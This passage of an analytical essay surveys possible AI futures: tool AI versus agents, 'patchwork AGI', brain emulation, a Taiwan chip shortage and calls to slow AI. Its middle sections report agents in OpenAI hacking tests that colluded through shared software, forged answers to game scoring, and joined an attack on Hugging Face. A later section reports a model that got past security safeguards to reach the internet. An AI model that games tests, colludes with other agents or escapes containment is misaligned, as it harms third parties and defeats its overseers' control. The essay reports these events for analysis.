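The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, treats the tool future more openly as a choice. Its *AI Pathways*, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote in 2025 after interviewing experts, contains two scenarios. The Tool AI pathway explores what would happen if society scaled up controllable systems that assist people instead of acting for them. In the other, d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups build technology from the bottom up and prioritise defences and privacy. The institute chose these two because people often mention them but rarely describe them in practical detail.

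The tool AI pathway limits what a system may do by itself, while d/acc spreads control over technology and strengthens defences against its misuse. Combining them would be possible but awkward, because a government can police limits on autonomy more easily when only a few companies make the powerful systems. The d/acc pathway also comes close to the future in which strong open models spread and society copes, which CFG's scenarios and Barak's essay both left out.

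Tool AI can work technically only if systems without much autonomy can deliver the cures, inventions and cheap expertise that people expect from AGI. In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the pathway, distinguishes between autonomy, generality and capability. He argues that a system with two of these properties can be useful but needs careful management, and he would forbid systems with high levels of all three. This would still permit a very knowledgeable general system that only answers questions, or a superhuman system confined to one field. He doesn't claim that every tool is safe.

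Aguirre's line is fairly easy to cross, however. Programmers can turn a general question-answering model into an agent by adding software that lets it use a computer and feeds the results back to it. A law against highly autonomous systems would therefore have to control who can obtain a model or what people do with it after its release. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a May 2026 episode from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre asks for legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. His proposal needs international cooperation because a country that restricted itself to tools might otherwise worry about falling behind one that didn't.

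Advanced AI could lead to a bad world even if people keep it as a tool. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak describe a world called "Futurama" in which AI does many expert tasks very cheaply, sometimes better than any human, but remains a tool. They expect this world to be good for humanity on the whole. Their "AI-Dystopia" has similar technology, but governments and companies use it for surveillance, and a small elite takes most of the gains. They add that some people might call the same future Futurama while others call it a dystopia.

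### Would agents outcompete tools?

The main objection to the tool future is that agents will outcompete tools, because a tool has to wait for a person. Suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on a scan, eight examining it and two checking and signing the report. Even a tool that examines scans instantly lets the radiologist handle at most five times as many, because the two minutes remain. An agent that reads the scan, sends the report and books the follow-up appointment removes that limit. A hospital that used such agents could charge less, and other hospitals would feel pressure to copy it.

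One reply is that the two minutes are worth paying for. If a check costs $20 and catches one harmful error in every 1,000 scans, it pays for itself when such an error costs more than $20,000, which is a low threshold in medicine. If the AI improves and the check catches only one error in 100,000 scans, the error has to cost more than $2 million. The economic case for keeping a person involved therefore weakens as AI improves, unless the law makes errors more expensive for whoever chose to remove the person. This makes liability the most important item on Aguirre's list, at least within a single country.

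Drexler replies instead that self-modifying general agents would add little value once people had a full range of services, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. People can also guide and monitor AI research without approving every step, so oversight need not slow it down. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would put an AI in charge of its foreign policy. They are less convincing for someone who wants to leave an AI running with instructions to make as much money as possible, because most of the appeal for that person is not having to supervise it.

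By 2026 companies were using agents as well as tools. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) described agents already at work in niches from narrow automated workflows to general personal assistants. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one series of hacking tests, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse. Although they study the dangers of agents, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", because reading everything themselves would have taken far too long. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits. Human checking still mattered, because one automated search for tampered records missed several cases that the investigators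 noticed.

AI companies and AI researchers probably adopt agents sooner than hospitals do, so these examples are weak evidence of how much authority ordinary employers have given to agents. But they are evidence against the Tool AI pathway happening by default, because companies would now have to give up, or heavily restrict, a kind of product they already use.

The same evidence counts less against Drexler's model, because he included stable, task-oriented agents among the services. He was further off about the underlying technology. One large language model can translate, write code and explain a contract, so a single system now provides much of the breadth he expected from many separate services. Looking back after four years in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model still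 fitted reality quite well. His claim of a good fit seems fair for the way companies package AI as products, but rather generous for the language models themselves.

The tool future would look more likely if insurers started charging much more to cover AI that acts without human approval, or if the main AI powers agreed on limits to autonomy. It would look less likely if hospitals and banks began to drop human approval for serious decisions. Obedient behaviour by the AI would be a poor signpost, because hostile systems could pretend to be docile tools until they were ready to act, a scenario Aaronson and Barak also describe.

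Aaronson and Barak deliberately gave their worlds no probabilities. Foresight and Metaculus have opened forecasting questions on milestones in both pathways, and forecasters can answer them until 2030. The answers will give a probability for each milestone, but estimating the probability of a whole pathway would also require assumptions about how the milestones depend on each other.

### General ability from many agents

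Tomašev and his co-authors work at Google DeepMind. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform, and they argue that a network of agents might meet this definition before any single agent does. They call this "patchwork AGI". Kilian's *Shadow Intelligent Networks* had a similar outcome, but Tomašev and colleagues explain in more detail how the world might get there:

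1. Every AI system has uneven skills. The same model can solve a problem at PhD level and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one.
2. Agents become specialists. Developers give each one the tools and control software that suit a particular field, and this can make it worse at other things.
3. Customers have a reason to keep the specialists. The most advanced models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses often buy something cheaper that is good enough.
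4. Shared standards let agents work together. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills.
5. Agents send each task to whichever agent does it best. If none can do it, they split it into parts or work on it together.
6. As the network gains skills, it eventually covers everything that people routinely do.

The paper illustrates the fifth step with a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The coordinator then writes the summary. According to the paper, the group can produce the report even though no single agent can.

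All four agents in this example could be copies of one model with different tools, which weakens the example. A developer could give that model all the tools at once, turning the patchwork into a single fairly general agent. The argument holds only if the differences between agents last, and two of its steps are open to doubt here.

The first is the claim that individual systems have uneven skills. At the end of 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could complete only software tasks that would take a skilled person less than three hours. By May 2026, the best models had reached 16 hours, the limit of what METR can measure reliably. Models that complete longer tasks can still have gaps in their skills, but this scenario requires those gaps to last until the network has filled them, and single models are improving quickly.

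The third step is doubtful too. According to the paper, specialists may remain slightly cheaper even if the best models fall in price. But that slight saving has to cover the cost of finding the right agents, connecting them and checking what they pass on. Handovers also add errors. If each handover has an independent 98% chance of success and nobody catches mistakes, a job with 10 handovers succeeds about 82% of the time and one with 50 about 36%. Good checking can fix many of these errors, but it costs money.

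Tomašev and colleagues recognise that adoption costs will determine how quickly a network of agents grows. They compare agents with electricity and information technology, which did little to raise productivity until businesses reorganised to use them. If agents remain hard to connect, the network will stay sparse. If common standards make connecting them almost free, it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. A better coordinating program could also very quickly turn existing agents into a much more capable system, without any individual agent improving. Agents might also buy skills from each other without a coordinator.

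The paper also accepts a weaker form of patchwork AGI, in which agents set the goals and hire people for narrow jobs such as physical work. Limiting the human role in this way is sensible, because otherwise any group of agents with a capable person in charge could count as general.

Drexler's services and the patchwork have much the same structure, and Tomašev and colleagues cite him as a forerunner. But Drexler argued that a system of services isn't equivalent to a single agent pursuing a goal. Tomašev and colleagues think agents can form group agents, as people do in corporations, with aims that may differ from those of their members. If they are right, testing every service separately before release wouldn't be enough.

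### Two episodes from 2026

Moltbook, an online forum that opened in early 2026, gave the public its first look at AI agents talking to each other in large numbers. Agents wrote the posts, and humans were only supposed to watch. The forum showed that agents could sustain a conversation, but it is poor evidence of coordination because people set up the agents and could tell them what to write. When agents appeared to found a movement, readers couldn't tell whether any of it was the agents' own idea.

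The July incident at OpenAI is better evidence, because METR could trace almost any message to its sender and compare the messages with about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. OpenAI had meant the agents in its hacking tests to work in isolation. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July agents began leaving messages for each other through software they all used. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

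One agent became a coordinator within a day, although nobody had assigned one. It joined about ten hours after the main message board began and was soon handing out work on several projects. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of the work it gave them. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through others.

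The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, when an agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another looked up how long a colleague had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and took over when no one vetoed. Some agents created mailboxes, apparently unaware that another agent had already tried the idea, and others then copied them. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were.

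Some results were beyond any agent working alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't normally learn anything from the scoring that follows. On the board, agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after their own runs had ended. Some also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would help the group. Others recruited for these experiments, approaching agents with little budget left.

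But the group never reached its goal, because its agents shared a mistaken belief as efficiently as they shared everything else. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to forge the answers the test required. They didn't rely on this because they expected a second check of how they had got the answers, and hundreds of them spent days looking for a way around it. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so an agent that submitted its forged answer would have passed. METR couldn't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

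The agents' coordination was uneven. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, too little time for anyone to respond. Another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Agents also overwrote each other's work.

METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part in the attack. However, these agents had already found the board and started using it, and they were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the discussion of METR's account on LessWrong, describes an agent that refused to take part after concluding that the activity was malicious. One reader there criticised OpenAI for the restrictive terms it set for the investigators. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove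 non-public information from the published account, though METR said that no important information had been removed without a note in the text.

The incident supports some steps of the patchwork argument much better than others. It shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without a human plan, and that a group can do things its members can't. However, the agents came from a few models and mostly had the same kind of problem, so this wasn't a network of specialists filling gaps in each other's skills. Trade played little part, although METR found a few agents offering help in return for help. All the work was in computing and hacking, while general ability requires a group to succeed across many fields.

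Tomašev and colleagues suggest signs that a patchwork AGI is forming, and three of them would work as signposts:

- Groups of agents regularly complete harder tasks than the best single agent can, in more and more fields.
- New combinations of agents produce new abilities at an increasing rate.
- Some agents settle into lasting clusters that exchange far more information with each other than with the rest of the network.

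Only a company that can see the traffic between agents could observe the third sign. Even such a company might notice it late, since OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, two months before the attack. Tomašev and colleagues call patchwork AGI "highly plausible" but give no probability, and no one else appears to have published one.

They propose that agents should trade in markets cut off from the open internet, with controlled access to outside data and human approval before anything affects the real world. The July incident suggests that this would be hard. OpenAI wanted complete isolation, but the agents still found a way to communicate through software they needed for their work. Operators of an agent market would have a harder job, because they would have to let agents communicate and decide which messages to allow.

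## Copying a human brain before building general AI

Engineers would have to train every tool or agent in the scenarios above, but in whole brain emulation they would copy an existing intelligence by building a computer model that works the way a brain does. Anyone who could run such a model of a human brain would have human-level machine intelligence without having worked out how to design it. None of CFG's nine questions allows for this. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The main published estimates put a human emulation well after 2036. Unlike ten-dollar oil, this scenario qualifies as a wild card, because people have examined it and judged it unlikely any time soon.

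An emulation reproduces the processes inside the brain that cause its outputs, while a simulation only has to produce the right outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

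*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap based on a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sets out the standard plan. Researchers first scan a preserved brain in enough detail to see how its cells connect. They then turn the scan into a model, with equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Finally, they run the model on a computer and give it a real or virtual body so it has something to sense and control.

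### Scanning the brain

Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. This produces a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

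In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. In 2025 another consortium published its map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2% of a mouse brain. This sample has about 120,000 neurons, fewer than the fly brain, but ten times as many synapses. People have proofread only a small fraction of the map. The largest mapped human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain.

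A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 620,000 times the fly's 139,255. The difference in synapses is even larger, because human neurons make more connections. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, puts the number of human synapses at 170 trillion, about 3.4 million times the fly's.

Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, writes in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome in the 1980s and costs about $100 in recent projects on small animals. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold in four decades, and it would have to fall another 10,000-fold, to one cent, to bring the total down to about $1 billion.

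AI has started to cut the largest of these costs, human proofreading. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that Schons says cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost between about $90 million and $260 million. Expansion microscopy also helps by swelling the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can see its synapses. Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years, while the McGovern Institute at MIT reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years. Even with these methods, Schons expects the first human map to cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices.

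### Why the wiring is not enough

Suppose neuron C receives ten synapses from neuron A and five from neuron B, and each active synapse adds one unit of input. If C needs at least 12 units to fire, it fires only when A and B are both active. If it needs only 4, either one is enough. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, but C computes "A and B" in the first and "A or B" in the second.

A connectome doesn't contain C's threshold. It also leaves out the exact strength of each synapse and the delay before a signal takes effect, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Electron microscopes show little of the brain's chemistry, so researchers have to infer whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. Most models also omit hormones and other signalling chemicals, which change how neurons respond as an animal gets hungry or tired.

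Researchers could get some of the missing values by recording neurons in a living animal. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* cover about half of its 300 or so. Watching neurons often isn't enough, because different sets of values can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. The worm's wiring has been public since 1986, but there is still no faithful emulation of the worm. Schons attributes some of this delay to how the worm twists and swings its head, which makes its neurons unusually hard to follow.

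The best evidence that wiring explains much of how a brain works is a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. They gave every neuron the same threshold and timing, and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. It is surprising that such a crude model works. However, flies are a favourable case, because their brains are very similar from one fly to the next and, as Mineault notes, learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does.

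Learning may be the hardest part to copy. Most brain models freeze the strength of their connections, so they can respond to events but can't form new memories. A scan that destroys the brain captures a single moment and can't show how synapses change over days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that slightly wrong rules for these changes would probably alter a person as long-term drug use does, so that they were still recognisable but had different moods and personality. Neuroscientists don't agree on what a scan would need to capture. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them and found that 70.5% agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on the pattern of connections and their strengths, but there was no consensus on which physical features matter.

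### Running the model

The computers needed to copy a human brain are closer to ready than the data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to simulate 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain, at 1/120 of real speed. But they had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, according to Schons.

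In March 2026, the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's video showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating, with its brain activity displayed alongside. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the method. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, software activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. After the model runs for 15 milliseconds, the software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

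Those controllers produce most of the behavior that impressed viewers. A real fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, and Eon's model had none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a rebuttal published later that month, pointed out that three simple rules could replace the brain model: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. Even Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests.

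Since December, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had been connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and training it to walk. The team published its results in response to Eon's announcement. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used the same training technique, deep reinforcement learning, but Eon's account describes connections set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Brunton's experiment may therefore not reproduce Eon's method. It does show that lifelike walking is poor evidence that a brain model is accurate, since a model of a worm's nervous system can produce it in a virtual fly. A fairer test would replace the fly's wiring with random wiring and check whether the behaviour gets worse. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the model was "not a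 full blown copy of a fly".

By September there was a larger fly map, which covered the whole central nervous system of a male and had more than 166,000 neurons by Tom's Hardware's count. Hobbyists soon used it to play video games. In most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find, the wiring contributed little to the play, and the fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned only one track. The map is more important than these demonstrations because it includes the nerve cord, which Eon had to work without.

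### Hanson's economy of copied people

*Brain Emulation Roadmap* records that the Oxford workshop deliberately left out social and economic consequences. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, analyzed them in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that emulations, which he calls ems, arrive before any other human-level AI, and applied standard economics to workers who can be copied.

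Suppose an emulated lawyer earns $50 an hour and the computer running her costs $5 an hour. Someone can profit by running a second copy, then a third, until there are so many lawyers that the wage falls to about $5. Hanson infers that competition would push most wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. Employers would copy the most productive people, so most ems would descend from perhaps a few hundred humans. Many would think about a thousand times faster than people do, and the economy might double every month or so. Ordinary humans could no longer compete for jobs, and those with investments would live on them. The era might last only a year or two, though it would feel far longer to the ems.

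His ems have to be cheap and fast, and the first ones probably wouldn't be. The *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* post estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $40,000 an hour, and could run at most about five times faster than a person. An hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. If computing costs halved every two years, it would take 11 to 15 years just to close that gap. The estimate needs independent checking, because the author says Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote the appendices containing the detailed calculation. Researchers might also train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, but nobody knows how well the smaller network would preserve a person's behaviour over months.

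Other critics accept that ems could be cheap but doubt Hanson's account of their society. His colleague Bryan Caplan argued that people would copy the most docile minds and treat them as slaves, so ems would behave less like the ambitious workers in the book. Ems also may not stay as human as Hanson expects, because evolution shaped the brain under constraints that don't apply to software, and companies would have strong reasons to replace ems with something better. Hanson thinks minds are too tangled to redesign quickly. That is plausible for editing an emulation, but it wouldn't prevent a competitor from building AI from scratch.

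Hanson's assumption that brain emulation would come before general AI has held up worst. He had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in 20 years, and they typically answered 5% to 10%. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, leaving plenty of time for emulation to come first. Few AI researchers would give those answers now. His economic analysis may still be useful without brain emulation, since his argument about wages applies to any worker that can be copied cheaply, including an AI agent.

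### Could emulation still come first?

Published estimates of the timing differ by most of a century:

| Source | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025, median neuroscientist | Worm around 2045 | Around 2065 | Around 2125 |
| Schons, 2026 | Fish larva or fly in 3 to 8 years | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Eon's plan, as reported by The Decoder, March 2026 | Announced in 2026, disputed | Within two years | No date |

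Schons calls his dates optimistic, and they depend on first succeeding with a small animal. He allows 20 to 50 extra years for the human brain, which could delay a human emulation until almost 2100. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) also puts human emulation a few decades away, but it draws on the same 2025 report and quotes Schons, so it adds little independent support. Schons is predicting a generic human brain assembled from many people's data. Hanson's economy depends on copies of particular people with their skills intact, which would probably take longer.

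Faster AI progress would probably bring emulation sooner, but make it less likely to arrive before AGI. AI can trace neurons and design experiments, but it can't speed up the chemistry much. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and a careful team would want to copy a mouse brain before destroying a human one. The post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that even if AGI arrived tomorrow, emulation would take at least about another year. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up every stage, because many depend on handling tissue.

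If the Metaculus forecast of October 2032 is right, AGI will arrive about 15 years before even Schons's date. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast of 2050 is right, AGI and emulation could arrive at around the same time. A long halt to AI development could also give emulation time to catch up, if the halt spared brain research and the large computers it needs. The LessWrong post gives a rough guess of about 1% for the chance that the world agrees on such a halt and has a real use for emulations.

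These forecasts explain why people concerned with advanced AI lost interest in emulation. In 2008, its main appeal was that it required no theory of intelligence, since copying a working brain would be enough. Language models turned out not to need such a theory either, and they were useful long before they were finished. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation would help make AI safer, but says he is less sure now because AI is moving so fast. According to an estimate in the LessWrong post, spending $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about nine days, mostly because later AI systems would redo the work.

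However, the odds are low partly because emulation gets so little money. Work aimed specifically at it probably receives tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. The post's author expects emulation to come after AGI but accepts that funding it on the scale of AI would bring it meaningfully closer. Emulation would look more likely if a government started funding brain mapping at anything like that level, or if a fly model correctly predicted how real flies behave in situations its builders had never tested.

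## AI development interrupted by a chip shortage or an agreed pause

Brain emulation could catch up with AI if AI development stopped for long enough. Forecasts of general AI usually assume that companies can keep buying chips and that governments will let them keep training more capable models. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and an agreement between governments could stop the training. In either case, AI might improve quickly for several years and then slow down sharply. A plan that covers only steady fast or steady slow progress would not prepare anyone for this.

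### From Taiwan to the data centre

Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026). Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States but relies almost entirely on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture them. TSMC's most important plants are in north-west Taiwan, less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese mainland. Infobae also puts Taiwan's share of the world's silicon wafers above 70%, but this figure is probably its share of chips made to order for other firms, since Japanese companies lead in blank wafers.

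China could cut off Taiwan's chip supply without destroying anything by blockading the island, which would stop finished chips from leaving and fuel and chemicals from arriving. The factories could restart once the blockade ended. An invasion could wreck them or leave them under Chinese control. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who now runs the defence business of the software company Palantir, warned that China could then hold the rest of the world hostage economically, according to World Journal's *美前議員示警：AI競賽恐促習近平奪台 拿台積電挾持全球*.

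If Taiwan makes 90% of the most advanced chips, factories elsewhere, including TSMC's plants abroad, make about 10%. They would have to increase their output tenfold to restore the old total without Taiwan. Even if they doubled it every two years, this would take between six and seven years. Existing stocks would help for a while, but they are unlikely to be large because AI companies have been buying chips about as fast as they can get them.

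Chips already in data centres would keep working. After a blockade began, a company could still run its existing models for customers and train new ones about as large as its last, but it could not expand as planned. A company with 100,000 chips that planned to double that number every year would expect to have 800,000 after three years. If it received only a tenth of each planned delivery, it would have 170,000.

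Better software would make up part of the difference. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given result every year, after three years the 170,000 chips would do the work of 1.36 million today. That is about 14 times what the company started with, compared with the 64 times it had planned. So a shortage would probably slow AI a great deal without stopping it. The slowdown would be worse if companies reserved their chips for their most profitable customers, as Barak imagined in his "hot mess", because researchers would have fewer for experiments.

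Earlier scenario sets barely covered a chip shortage or an agreed pause. CFG included a war over Taiwan only as part of a superpower conflict, and in Barak's story the shortage comes from a public backlash. Shell's planners were more thorough about oil and listed the absence of war among the conditions for their "three miracles" scenario. Forecasts of AI progress depend on much the same condition, but few forecasters state it.

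### Would China do it?

People have long hoped that Taiwan's chip factories would deter Beijing from invading, because so much of the world's economy, including China's, depends on them. Gallagher argues that AI is reversing this effect, known as the "Silicon Shield" theory. If the United States gets far ahead in AI, he says, China's president, Xi Jinping, may decide to act while he still can, because China might never catch up.

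American policy may also have weakened the shield, because a country that cannot buy the best chips loses less when the factory that makes them shuts down. The United States restricts China's access to these chips, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Still, Gallagher has long favoured a hard line on China and works for a major supplier to the Pentagon. He is also reasoning about Xi's incentives without direct evidence of Xi's intentions. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that Taiwan is an internal matter and that the two sides should cooperate more on semiconductors.

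The most commonly cited date for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is 2027. According to Antena 3's *China a folosit inteligența artificială pentru a simula invadarea Taiwanului*, Xi has ordered the army to be ready to invade by then. That is a deadline for readiness, and an army can be ready for years without fighting. Recent exercises are better evidence that China is preparing seriously, though exercises can also be meant to intimidate. In late October and early November 2026 it placed more than 100 ships in the waters near Taiwan, its largest naval deployment so far, and it practised landing troops on a beach for several weeks.

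Antena 3 also describes a simulation by a Chinese start-up, BladeAI, in which China disables much of Taiwan's defences within 48 hours. The goal is an air and naval blockade of the central and northern Taiwan Strait, the side of the island where TSMC's main plants are. The 48-hour figure deserves little weight, because BladeAI had been promoting part of the software for military use and had a commercial reason to make success look quick.

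AI might also help start a war that cuts off the supply of chips needed to develop it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments set clear limits. He added that there are still no concrete scenarios for how an AI error could trigger or prolong a war, and called for working them out before serious harm occurs.

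### Yearly risk and ten-year risk

A planner without a trusted forecast can still work out what a small yearly risk would mean over a decade. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a conflict that stops Taiwan's chip exports is 3% a year. If that risk stays constant and each year is independent, the chance of getting through ten years without such a conflict is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, which leaves a ten-year risk of about 26%.

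Adding 3% ten times gives 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts a decade with two conflicts twice. A more common mistake is to round 3% down to zero every year. An organisation that plans one year at a time could reasonably ignore the risk in each annual plan and still face a one-in-four chance of being caught unprepared by 2036.

Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If Gallagher is right, the risk rises as American AI improves. Nobody knows the true figure either. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average is still 3%, and the ten-year risk is either about 10% or about 40%. Those two average 25%, almost the same as before, but a company might accept a 10% risk and pay a lot to protect itself against a 40% risk.

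At 3% a year, the chance of a conflict in the six years before October 2032, Metaculus's forecast date for general AI, is about 17%. The forecasters may already have allowed for this by choosing a somewhat later date, but a reader can't tell from the date alone. The same date could reflect an expectation of steady progress to 2032, or a mix of scenarios in which general AI arrives sooner and others in which progress stalls for years.

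### How slowing AI became a mainstream idea

People have openly campaigned for a pause. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* names Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, did not sign, and the laboratories did not pause. Some critics of the AI industry also objected to the letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell argued that it concentrated on hypothetical future threats and ignored the harm people were already doing with AI.

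Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

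He changed his mind because AI had started to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet. This argument for slowing down is narrower than the one in the 2023 letter. It depends on whether researchers can learn enough from present models within a year or two to make later ones safe.

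In July 2026, more than 1,000 AI company employees working on the most advanced models signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction can build AI above a specified level of capability. The employees asked only for the means to slow down, which is less than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, but they would have to carry out any slowdown themselves.

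Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed the essay. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society to AI.

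These executives accepted the idea of slowing down, but most of them have not endorsed a stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Newspapers that describe him as calling for a pause are therefore wrong.

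President Trump objects even to much of this. He told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it". His government has backed a voluntary accord with the AI companies, and Amodei credits the accord with encouraging independent evaluators across the industry. By contrast, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

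### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI paused model training twice in 2026. In the summer it paused some of the training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing the model. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the September pause made it lose ground to competitors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

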